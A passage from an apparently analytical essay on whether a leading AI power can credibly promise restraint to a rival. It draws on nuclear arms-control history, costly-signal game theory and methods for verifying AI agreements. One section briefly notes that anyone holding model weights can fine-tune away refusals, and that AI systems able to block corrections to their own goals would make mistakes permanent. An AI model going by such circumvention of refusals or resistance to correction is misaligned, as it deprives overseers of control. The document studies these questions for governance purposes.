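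The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safely, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed. When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

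There is a theoretical reason to expect falling behind to have some effect. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard is most likely to cut corners when it strongly opposes the leader and is close enough to have a chance of winning. They compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but could still win by cheating, whereas a runner much further back gives up. The experiment did not vary how hostile the players were to each other, so it cannot properly test that explanation.

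The players also risked only their own earnings and could neither share technology nor attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about preventive war. It is more useful as evidence that people take risks when a rival does, which makes the threat to resume racing easier to believe. It also suggests that a government might restart the race if it wrongly suspected its rival of cheating.

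## What the nuclear bargain of technology for restraint achieved

Stafford and Trager based their proposed AI pact on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but the United States first tried to trade atomic technology for restraint in 1946. It was then the only country with the bomb, and it most needed to persuade its main rival, the Soviet Union.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. Under the plan, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than any government to recognise misuse. Countries could run research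 reactors and produce some power under licence, using material leased from the Authority.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge, but only after the system of control was working. Other countries would have to admit the Authority much sooner, since one of its first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and take control of it. The American offer was also "subject of course to our constitutional processes", so the Senate might reject the treaty.

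Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time for debate. But without vetoes, a majority would decide, and the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in 1946.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. On 24 July he rejected the American plan outright, as Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) recounts. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet officials argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

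Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would learn where Soviet mines and laboratories were while American bombers could still attack them. If the deal then collapsed, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs without being able to check whether Stalin was building some. Dividing the deal into smaller steps would have helped only a little, because neither government could take back information it had revealed.

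American behaviour did not make the offer more reassuring. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, and a month later President Truman signed a law that stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

The commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A better offer might have failed too. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin already had a bomb project, and Baruch said that another country might need only several years to succeed. A state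 that expects to catch up that soon has little reason to accept permanent inspection, and China, which is a few months behind in AI, has even less.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb, President Eisenhower proposed a programme that became known as Atoms for Peace. He wanted the nuclear powers to donate uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but most of the help went directly from one government to another, as research reactors, fuel and training. Recipients promised to use what they received peacefully, but they did not usually have to promise never to build a bomb by other means.

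American officials expected sharing civilian nuclear technology to bring influence. A 1957 National Security Council report, quoted in Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), predicted that American leadership in peaceful technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. India showed how weak this influence could be. It made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, and described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

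The Soviet Union went further with China. It helped build the enrichment plant at Lanzhou and in 1957 promised a sample atomic bomb. As relations worsened, Moscow broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China finished the plant without them and tested a bomb in 1964.

### What each side gave under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire any, and in return could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes with help from the members able to supply it. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *At What Cost Perfection?* describes disarmament as part of what these five had to give in return, along with earlier steps such as a ban on nuclear tests. All five still have nuclear weapons, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 has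 never come into force.

The IAEA checks the promise by accounting for nuclear material. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors count fuel, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, in time for governments to react. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but it reports violations to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

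Inspectors at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, so they missed Iraq's secret enrichment effort in the 1980s. American intelligence also missed it. Miller cites a 1983 CIA report that found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and assumed it would need a foreign reactor, preferably one for generating power. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

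In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries can build them, and nine have them. Six of the nine, including Israel, had the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before signing the treaty. This is a much better outcome than Kennedy feared, but it doesn't show how much of the restraint was due to the promise of technology.

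### Did the help make bombs more likely?

According to *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), civil nuclear help raises the risk that a country will start a weapons programme, especially if it feels threatened. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, makes a country more likely to seek the bomb and to get it.

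Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, includes detailed estimates of how different factors change a country's chance of starting a weapons programme. He used two sets of start dates because scholars disagree about when some programmes began.

| Change in a country's situation | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| One more cooperation agreement | +11% | +12% |
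| One more military dispute per year | +51% | +31% |
| Reaching a basic level of heavy industry | +325% | +236% |
| Having a long-running rival | +868% | +751% |

On the first set of dates, a country would need about 21 extra agreements to raise its risk as much as a single rivalry does. But Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when it started its programme. Fuhrmann puts the increase in risk from those eight extra agreements at 88 percent, which is eight times the 11 percent for one agreement. The effects multiply in this kind of model, so the increase should be about 130 percent.

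The 11 percent estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and it depends heavily on choosing the right factors to include in the model. When Fuhrmann leaves out wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors, each agreement adds less than 2 percent. Including those factors is reasonable, because rich countries signed many agreements without wanting a bomb. Luxembourg, for example, had 63.

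Wanting a bomb could also lead governments to sign these agreements, since a government that wants one has good reason to ask for civil nuclear help. Fuhrmann tested for this by estimating both effects together and still found that agreements made weapons programmes more likely.

Miller disputes that building nuclear power stations makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He lists 28 countries that operated or started building power reactors but never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Only five countries had operated or started building power reactors before they pursued weapons, and of those only Argentina had a working one by then. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 percent for other countries.

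Those percentages rest on only one new weapons programme in the first group and 14 in the second. When Miller also counts reactors under construction, the result reverses, to 0.51 percent with a reactor and 0.20 percent without. Once he accounts for wealth and industry, the remaining difference cannot be distinguished from chance. His evidence is good enough to reject the idea that power stations usually lead to bombs, but not to rule out a moderate effect.

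Miller offers two reasons why the effect might be small. A power programme attracts inspectors and spies, so a secret weapons project alongside it is easier to discover. It also makes sanctions more painful, because a government caught building a bomb could lose its fuel supply. When he wrote, 31 countries had working power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. CNAS expects the United States to get less leverage from civil nuclear sales in future.

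Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because Fuhrmann counts agreements of every kind, including ones that only trained scientists, while Miller counts power reactors. Training gives a country knowledge that nobody can take back, whereas a power station usually needs foreign fuel for decades. If this explains their different findings, a leader in AI would get more restraint by providing services it has to keep supplying than by teaching its methods.

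### Alliances and threats

Suppliers' strategic interests did more than the treaty's bargain of technology for restraint to decide who received civil nuclear help. Fuhrmann's dissertation finds that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and were less willing to help countries with which they had been in conflict.

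The effect of civil nuclear help is hard to separate from that of military protection. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s while relying on the United States for their defence and much of their nuclear technology. Washington blocked or restricted sales of sensitive equipment to both. It also warned South Korea that their whole relationship, including the alliance, was at risk. South Korea gave way, but it stood to lose its military protection as well as its reactor fuel.

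Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, credits security guarantees with easing the fears of states that gave up nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's figures only partly support this. An alliance with a nuclear power has no clear effect on whether a state starts a weapons programme. Such an alliance cuts the chance of acquiring a bomb by 86 percent with one set of dates, but has no significant effect with the other.

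American governments sometimes put an alliance ahead of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes how Washington tacitly accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal and shared sensitive technology with West Germany to avoid alienating it.

The treaty's own effect is just as uncertain. Fuhrmann's estimates imply that members were about 90 percent less likely to start a weapons programme under one set of dates, but the effect is smaller and not statistically significant under the other. Governments that want a bomb also have good reason not to sign. A Stanton Foundation memo observes that most studies that attribute restraint to security, alliances or economics treat the treaty as marginal or irrelevant.

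That probably understates the value of inspection, which gives a government some confidence that its neighbours are not secretly building a bomb. The evidence that civil nuclear help persuaded governments to forgo the bomb is weaker. Stafford and Trager think it was important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine. But Egypt ratified the treaty only in 1981, after making peace with Israel, and Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, also received money and written assurances about its borders. Russia later broke those assurances. Reactor fuel and training may have helped persuade a government that was already inclined to agree, but there is little evidence that they could persuade one that feared for its survival.

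### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

The Soviet Union agreed in 1985 to help North Korea build a nuclear power reactor. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year, but construction of the reactor never began. According to Miller, by 1992 the IAEA thought North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs at plants it had built itself in secret.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection. In return, the United States promised to organise the construction of two power reactors by a target date of 2003, supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready, and move towards normal relations. North Korea had to account fully for its past nuclear work before receiving key reactor parts, but it could delay dismantling its frozen plants until the new reactors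 were nearly finished. This let it keep its bargaining power until late in the deal, which Baruch's proposal would not have allowed the Soviet Union to do.

Both sides fell short. The oil often arrived late, Washington was slow to lift sanctions, and the American-led consortium did not start building the first reactor until 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, which broke its commitment to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. North Korea's breach was more serious because it opened another route to a bomb while the United States was paying to keep the plutonium route closed.

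American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and restarted its reactor. It tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, the deal had stopped plutonium production for eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building in 1994. A temporary deal can be worth having, though eight years might seem short to a second-place state that expected to be permanently subordinate afterwards.

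### Iran and the 2015 deal

The United States broke the nuclear deal that Iran reached in 2015 with six world powers. Iran had agreed to give up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, remove about two thirds of its centrifuges and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions on Iran's oil, banks and trade.

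IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits on enrichment, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions. He objected to its terms because some of the limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles. European governments wanted to continue, but many of their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to American banks and customers. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

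The negotiators had found a way around the veto problem that troubled Baruch. If Iran cheated, any of the other participants could bring back UN sanctions, and Russia and China could not veto the decision. But the deal contained no comparable penalty for the United States if it broke the agreement, and Iran's main remedy was to resume enrichment.

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard's threat to resume its programme gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Iran's threat did not work on the United States, because the Trump administration expected sanctions to force Iran into a better deal, and the United States could also use force if Iran got too close to a bomb, as it did in 2025. A threat to resume helps a state much less when its rival can attack it without suffering unacceptable harm. China's nuclear arsenal makes it far safer from attack than Iran, but an American president could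 still withdraw promised benefits just as quickly.

### The rivalry the treaty did not restrain

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together because both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty set no limit on their own arsenals, which grew from a combined 39,000 or so warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986. Mutual vulnerability restrained the two superpowers, as did separate agreements from 1972 onwards in which each side accepted limits in return for limits on the other. The last arms limitation agreement between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and the Quincy Institute notes that no replacements are in sight.

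Most countries that received technology under the treaty could not seriously threaten the countries supplying it. If inspection worked, they also did not have to watch a hostile neighbour finish a weapon that they had agreed not to build. A second-place state in AI that accepted a similar bargain would be giving up the race while its main rival carried on. The Soviet Union in 1946 was closer to that position than any member of the treaty, and it refused the deal it was offered.

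The United States has also sold civil nuclear technology to China, a rival that already had the bomb. When it renewed the arrangement in 2015, officials argued that the deal would help them manage the risk of China diverting the technology to military use. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) attributes the renewal more to commercial pressure, since the American industry hoped to sell China dozens of reactors. In 2018 the Trump administration tightened the rules, accusing China of such diversion.

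## How a leader could make its promises believable

The Obama administration agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and President Trump abandoned it less than three years later, though American power had hardly changed. A second-place state that accepted a promise of shared benefits from AI would have to consider that a new president might break it, and how the leading state might behave once nobody could punish it.

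Patell and Guest study these problems for a narrower promise, which they call restraint. Under this policy, the United States would not threaten another state's survival, even if AI made that easy. It could do this without sharing any medicines or chips. In the condition for peace, restraint would raise D, what the second-place state gets if the leader stops sharing. A believable promise of restraint could therefore be worth more to a rival than a larger offer of benefits, which helps only if the leader keeps sharing.

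Both promises face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Penalties that matter to the United States today might not matter once it is dominant. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of American annual output, but it would be only 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Past good behaviour is also weak evidence, because a country that behaved well while others could resist it may behave differently once they can't.

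The type shift problem is that a leading power's intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious once the country can get more. No government has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival can't use past behavior to judge how the leader would act with it.

A leader's promise to share is hardest to believe when its rival most depends on it. If the leader is almost certain to gain a decisive advantage, the rival depends heavily on the promise but will soon lose the power to enforce it. The rival barely depends on the promise when such an advantage is unlikely, and the usual give-and-take of diplomacy can then enforce it.

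### Four kinds of costly signal

Any government can call itself peaceful, so the claim alone proves little. A costly signal requires the sender to give something up or take a risk. Patell and Guest use four categories of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid the cost by keeping its promise.

| Signal | When the leader pays | If it keeps its promise | Example |
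|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | It has still paid | Money spent to show good faith |
| Instalment cost | Later | It still pays | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets the payment back | A deposit with a third party |

They test these signals in a simple game adapted from Fearon's 1997 game, in which a player tries to show that it will fight. Here the leader tries to show that it won't. The leader is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival. The rival doesn't know which kind it faces, but it sees the leader's signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

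Suppose that an aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination and its rival would lose 100. In a war, each side would lose 30. If the leader holds back, both get zero.

A leader that has tied its hands suffers a penalty if it breaks its word. An aggressive leader that dominates its rival then gets 100 minus the penalty, so it keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least 100. With a penalty of 60, it would still gain 40 by cheating. The rival has to rely entirely on the penalty because it can't learn the leader's intentions from the pledge, which an aggressive leader would also make to avoid a war.

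The prospect of a damaged reputation probably wouldn't be enough to stop the leader from breaking its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States profited. Other governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its word, since ruling as a hated tyrant may be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt it would be enough.

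Sunk costs fail for a different reason. A restrained leader would give up as much as 30 to avoid a war in which it would lose 30. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 130, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100 later. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival can't use the sacrifice to tell which kind of leader it faces. A large gift to the rival early in the race would be a weak signal for the same reason, but it might still help if it made the rival harder to dominate, whatever the leader intended.

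Instalment costs fail in the same way, because the leader pays them whether or not it behaves well. Regular shipments of medicines or chips don't even count as instalment costs, because the leader can stop them.

Reducible costs are more promising. A deposit that the leader forfeits by attacking works even if voters and foreign governments care little about a broken promise. Like the penalty for breaking a pledge, the deposit must be worth at least 100 to an aggressive leader. In the game, the leader also loses the deposit if its rival attacks anyway, so it would want the rival's agreement before paying.

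The game can also show how much risk of a change in intentions a rival would accept. Suppose a restrained leader might turn aggressive after making its promise. The rival loses 100 if it waits and this happens, and 30 if it goes to war, so it waits only if the chance of the change is 30 percent or less. If each presidential election had a 10 percent chance of producing an aggressive president, the rival could tolerate at most three elections.

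Patell and Guest apply this limit to a pledge whose penalty is already large enough to stop an aggressive leader. That seems to be a mistake, because a leader that turned aggressive would still have no reason to cheat. The limit applies when the penalty is too small to deter whoever comes to power later, and it probably would be too small, given the power shift problem.

### Making it harder for a president to act alone

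American law could at least slow a president who wanted to break a promise of restraint. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking Congress, as in Libya in 2011 and against Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force against another state, which would give opponents of an attack a chance to object.

Such a law would need careful wording. The War Powers Consultation Act, a bill that failed in 2014, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A disarming strike by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Secret operations are a bigger gap, because current law lets a president limit reports of covert action to eight congressional leaders and sometimes delay even those.

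They also suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and ending a special status that lets the Pentagon hide its most secret weapons programmes from most of Congress. These steps require little sacrifice, and a rival would probably notice if the United States reversed them, but a later Congress or president could do so quickly. New rules for AI-designed weapons might also convince a rival that such weapons were close, which would raise its estimate of q.

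### Devices to bind a dominant leader

Patell and Guest describe several stronger devices that might keep a promise binding even if a president wanted to break it. They call most of these speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything so drastic today.

The most practical way for a leader to make its promises believable is to keep a large stock of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would still use them over the internet, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This avoids a problem with cash deposits, which is that the leader could wait to get its money back before attacking. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones, and a rival could treat a slowdown in deliveries as a warning.

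The main weakness is that a dominant leader might take the chips back by force. It would have to do this while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage both. Iran's bombing of Gulf data centres in 2026 shows that the host would also be taking a risk.

The deposit would also have to be worth as much to the leader as dominating its rival, and the leader would have to be unable to take it back. If another country could hold that much of the leader's power, the leader would not be dominant. A large enough deposit would therefore mean sharing power, which a leader would find much harder to accept than sharing money.

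A leader could also build weapons that can fire only in defence. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed these "active shields" in 1986. The coded locks that stop anyone from firing an American nuclear weapon without authorisation are a modest precedent, though they restrain individuals and not the government. A simpler kind of defensive weapon would shut down if it left a permitted area. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III missile that would shut down on entering a rival's airspace.

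Such a missile would be useless for retaliation, so the United States would give up part of its deterrent. To keep that deterrent, it would need a lock that opened after a real attack. The United States might then fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also have a reason to propose locking rules it secretly knew how to get around. Above all, the shields would have to make up most of the American arsenal, because a rival would worry about every weapon without a lock.

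A leader could also set up an automatic penalty for breaking its promises. For example, a switch might cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar mechanism, which could restore UN sanctions without being blocked by a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result. Patell and Guest suggest that China may already have a manual version of the power switch, because the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure.

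False alarms are the main problem with an automatic penalty. If the system had a 1 percent chance each year of punishing the United States by mistake, there would be an 18 percent chance of at least one such mistake in 20 years. A rival might also try to cause a false alarm. A way to cancel false alarms would solve this, but a dominant leader could use it to cancel real alarms too.

### AI systems that refuse to help

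American developers could train their AI systems to refuse requests that would violate another country's sovereignty. The companies already publish specifications of how their models should behave, and could add principles from the UN Charter to them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider AI that refuses to break international agreements probably feasible for the systems of that time, given a few years of serious work, but warn that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

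Users regularly find ways to make models do things their developers tried to prevent. The American government could do this more easily, because anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can remove its refusals with a little further training. A rival would therefore need assurance about every copy as well as the original.

A model that refused to plan an attack could still help scientists invent a better submarine detector, which the navy could then use without any AI. Patell and Guest note that a complete guarantee would have to cover such research and would block a lot of useful science.

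The most serious difficulty is carrying the guarantee over to later models. AI systems already help to build their successors, so each model would have to refuse to work on any new model that lacked the same guarantee. If that worked, the guarantee would be very strong, but mistakes would become permanent, because developers would deliberately have given up the ability to correct an AI system's goals when they turn out to be wrong.

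A weaker version could still be useful. If American rules required developers to include sovereignty in their specifications and to announce any change, a president who wanted an unrestricted model would have to break the rules or change them in public. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that specifications could help governments make treaties, because a state that knows how a rival's AI will behave can better judge the threat from it. This works only if the state can check that the model follows its specification.

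### Agreeing before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China should agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first. Each would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share its gains if it won. They argue that states would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance at everything.

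A sure 20 percent share and a 20 percent chance of everything give the same average share, so the argument depends on each extra bit of power or wealth being worth less than the one before. Suppose a state values a share at its square root. The sure 20 percent is then worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20, so the state would take the sure share unless its chance of winning everything was above about 45 percent. American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume that people are more cautious than this, but governments may not be.

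The leader can also gain from settling. With the same square-root values, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would give up as much as 19 percent of the total to be sure of the other 81. Its rival, with a 10 percent chance, would accept anything above 1 percent. If the leader's chance rose to 99 percent, it would give up no more than 2 percent, and after winning it would give up nothing. A rival should therefore want to settle early, while the leader could still lose.

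Overconfidence could prevent a deal. If both governments thought they had an 80 percent chance of winning, each would demand a share of at least 64 percent, and no division could satisfy both. They could agree only if neither put its chance above about 71 percent. The current American lead of several months is small enough that either side could still win, but American officials may not think so.

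The argument also fails for a government that regards anything less than dominance as defeat, because it would rather gamble than settle for a guaranteed 20 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope the size of the gains will discourage this attitude. If rivals stopped sabotaging each other, the total might grow so much that a smaller share would be worth more than winning a destructive race.

The two authors accept that the winner would have no incentive to share once superintelligence existed. They speak of a "binding agreement", but an early date only gives both governments a reason to sign, without making the agreement binding.

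Signing early helps with enforcement because the second-place state can still refuse to go ahead unless it gets inspections, chips in a neutral country or other safeguards. Promises alone would not constrain the winner. An early start also matters because safeguards take time to build and treaties often take years to negotiate.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide checking an AI agreement into two parts. Inspectors would have to show that a country's declared large-scale computing follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared computing. To believe an American promise of restraint, China would need to know that the American models it could examine would not help the United States dominate it, and that the United States had no other models.

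Ordinary benefit sharing is much easier to check, because a government can count the chips it receives and test whether a medicine works. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and heavy military use of AI.

| Agreement | Can states verify it now? | After five years of serious effort |
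|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver can tolerate misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The promises that would reassure a rival most are the hardest to verify. A second-place state can confirm that deliveries are arriving, but it has no reliable way to confirm that the leader is not designing weapons to disarm it. AI weapons are unlikely to be easy to check, which also weakens the case for the defensive locks described earlier.

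Some methods are ready now. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Governments could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, although a state might choose loyal employees for its most secret work. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research progresses substantially, it will still be possible to get around the more technical methods, such as security features inside chips and devices that monitor chips from outside.

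Neither country would trust a monitoring device that contained the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design that avoids this obstacle. It taps every cable into and out of a data centre and computes short digital fingerprints of all the traffic. The inspecting country receives only the fingerprints. It can later pick some at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data without revealing it to the inspectors.

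If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it. A simple optical splitter on the line to the inspectors lets the owner confirm that the inspectors receive only fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little for a government serious about an agreement. But the device would not help with a data centre that inspectors did not know existed.

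Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden data centres are the weakest point in verification. They cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and they think investigators could account for all but about a million of the rest. Satellites can usually spot a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. A site with the equivalent of 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. Even a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

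At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in three months. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements with numerical limits on training, and a run of that size would break two of them. The other two set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take 100,000 hidden chips more than nine months to reach. Removing the refusals from an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one, so a limit on large training runs is easier to check than a promise that no unrestricted copy exists.

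Inspection is also risky for the country that allows it. Inspectors who learn enough to confirm American restraint might also learn how to copy American models or where to attack them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could check sensitive claims without showing the underlying data to either government. They think a few years of intense work could make such checks possible on a large scale.

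Even perfect verification would only show that the leader was keeping its promise so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an IAEA for AI, like the original, would depend on governments' consent and could not force them to comply. A dominant leader could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002. Expelling them would warn its rival, but the warning would be useful only if the rival could still respond.

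### How much trust is enough

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to improve in many small steps, at different times in different fields. He wants the United States to use each new capability with restraint and to work with China on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He sees formal promises as only a starting point, because the two countries trust each other too little to rely on them. If progress is as gradual as he expects, the leader will have many chances to keep its word while its rival can still punish it. But a leader that planned to act aggressively later would also behave well until its rival could no longer punish it.

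In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), the political scientists Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in another sense. They want the United States to take on fewer military commitments and concentrate on its economy. In their view, Chinese progress in AI matters only if it threatens the American homeland, and Washington could rely less on punitive trade measures. Such a policy might make American domination seem less likely to Beijing, though the next president could reverse it. Lonergan and Jensen also expect AI to let the United States replace soldiers with drones without losing fighting power, which would reassure a rival less.

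Frelinger and Mueller rely less on trust. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, prepare to counter a rival's AI weapons, and keep its leaders' long-term options as wide as possible. This is sensible protection for the United States, but keeping options wide conflicts with believable restraint, which requires leaders to give up some options permanently.

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be making its promises believable for its own benefit, since a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. They recognise that rivals might use the threat of war to extract unreasonable commitments, and that their measures would probably fail against a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But no rival is likely to be so sure. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it,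 or that an American president would want to destroy another state. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

In the earlier numerical example, with q at 0.9, the second-place state had to believe there was at least a 56 percent chance that the leader would keep its word. Suppose the state expects the leader to want to cheat, but thinks three separate safeguards each have a 25 percent chance of stopping the leader. Together they have a 58 percent chance, which is just enough. If the state instead thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader won't want to cheat, the safeguards together need only about an 11 percent chance of stopping a leader that does.

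This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A president who controlled Congress might repeal a consultation law, rewrite the rules for AI models and dismiss the inspectors in the same month. Three safeguards that depend on American politics could therefore protect a rival little better than one. The rival would do better to ask for at least one safeguard outside American control, such as a stock of chips in a neutral country.

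## Where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails

Most plans for reassuring a rival in AI borrow from nuclear history, such as inspections, non-proliferation treaties or mutual vulnerability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics usually object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger. Advanced AI might also act against its developers' wishes, which a warhead cannot do.

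### Civil and military AI look alike

Inspectors can tell a nuclear power station from a bomb factory, and they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft while doing so. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspecting AI would be much harder. Military and civilian systems look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using them. Because so many companies and armed forces rely on AI, the inspectors would also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, in which governments prefer an arms race to the inspections that could end it.

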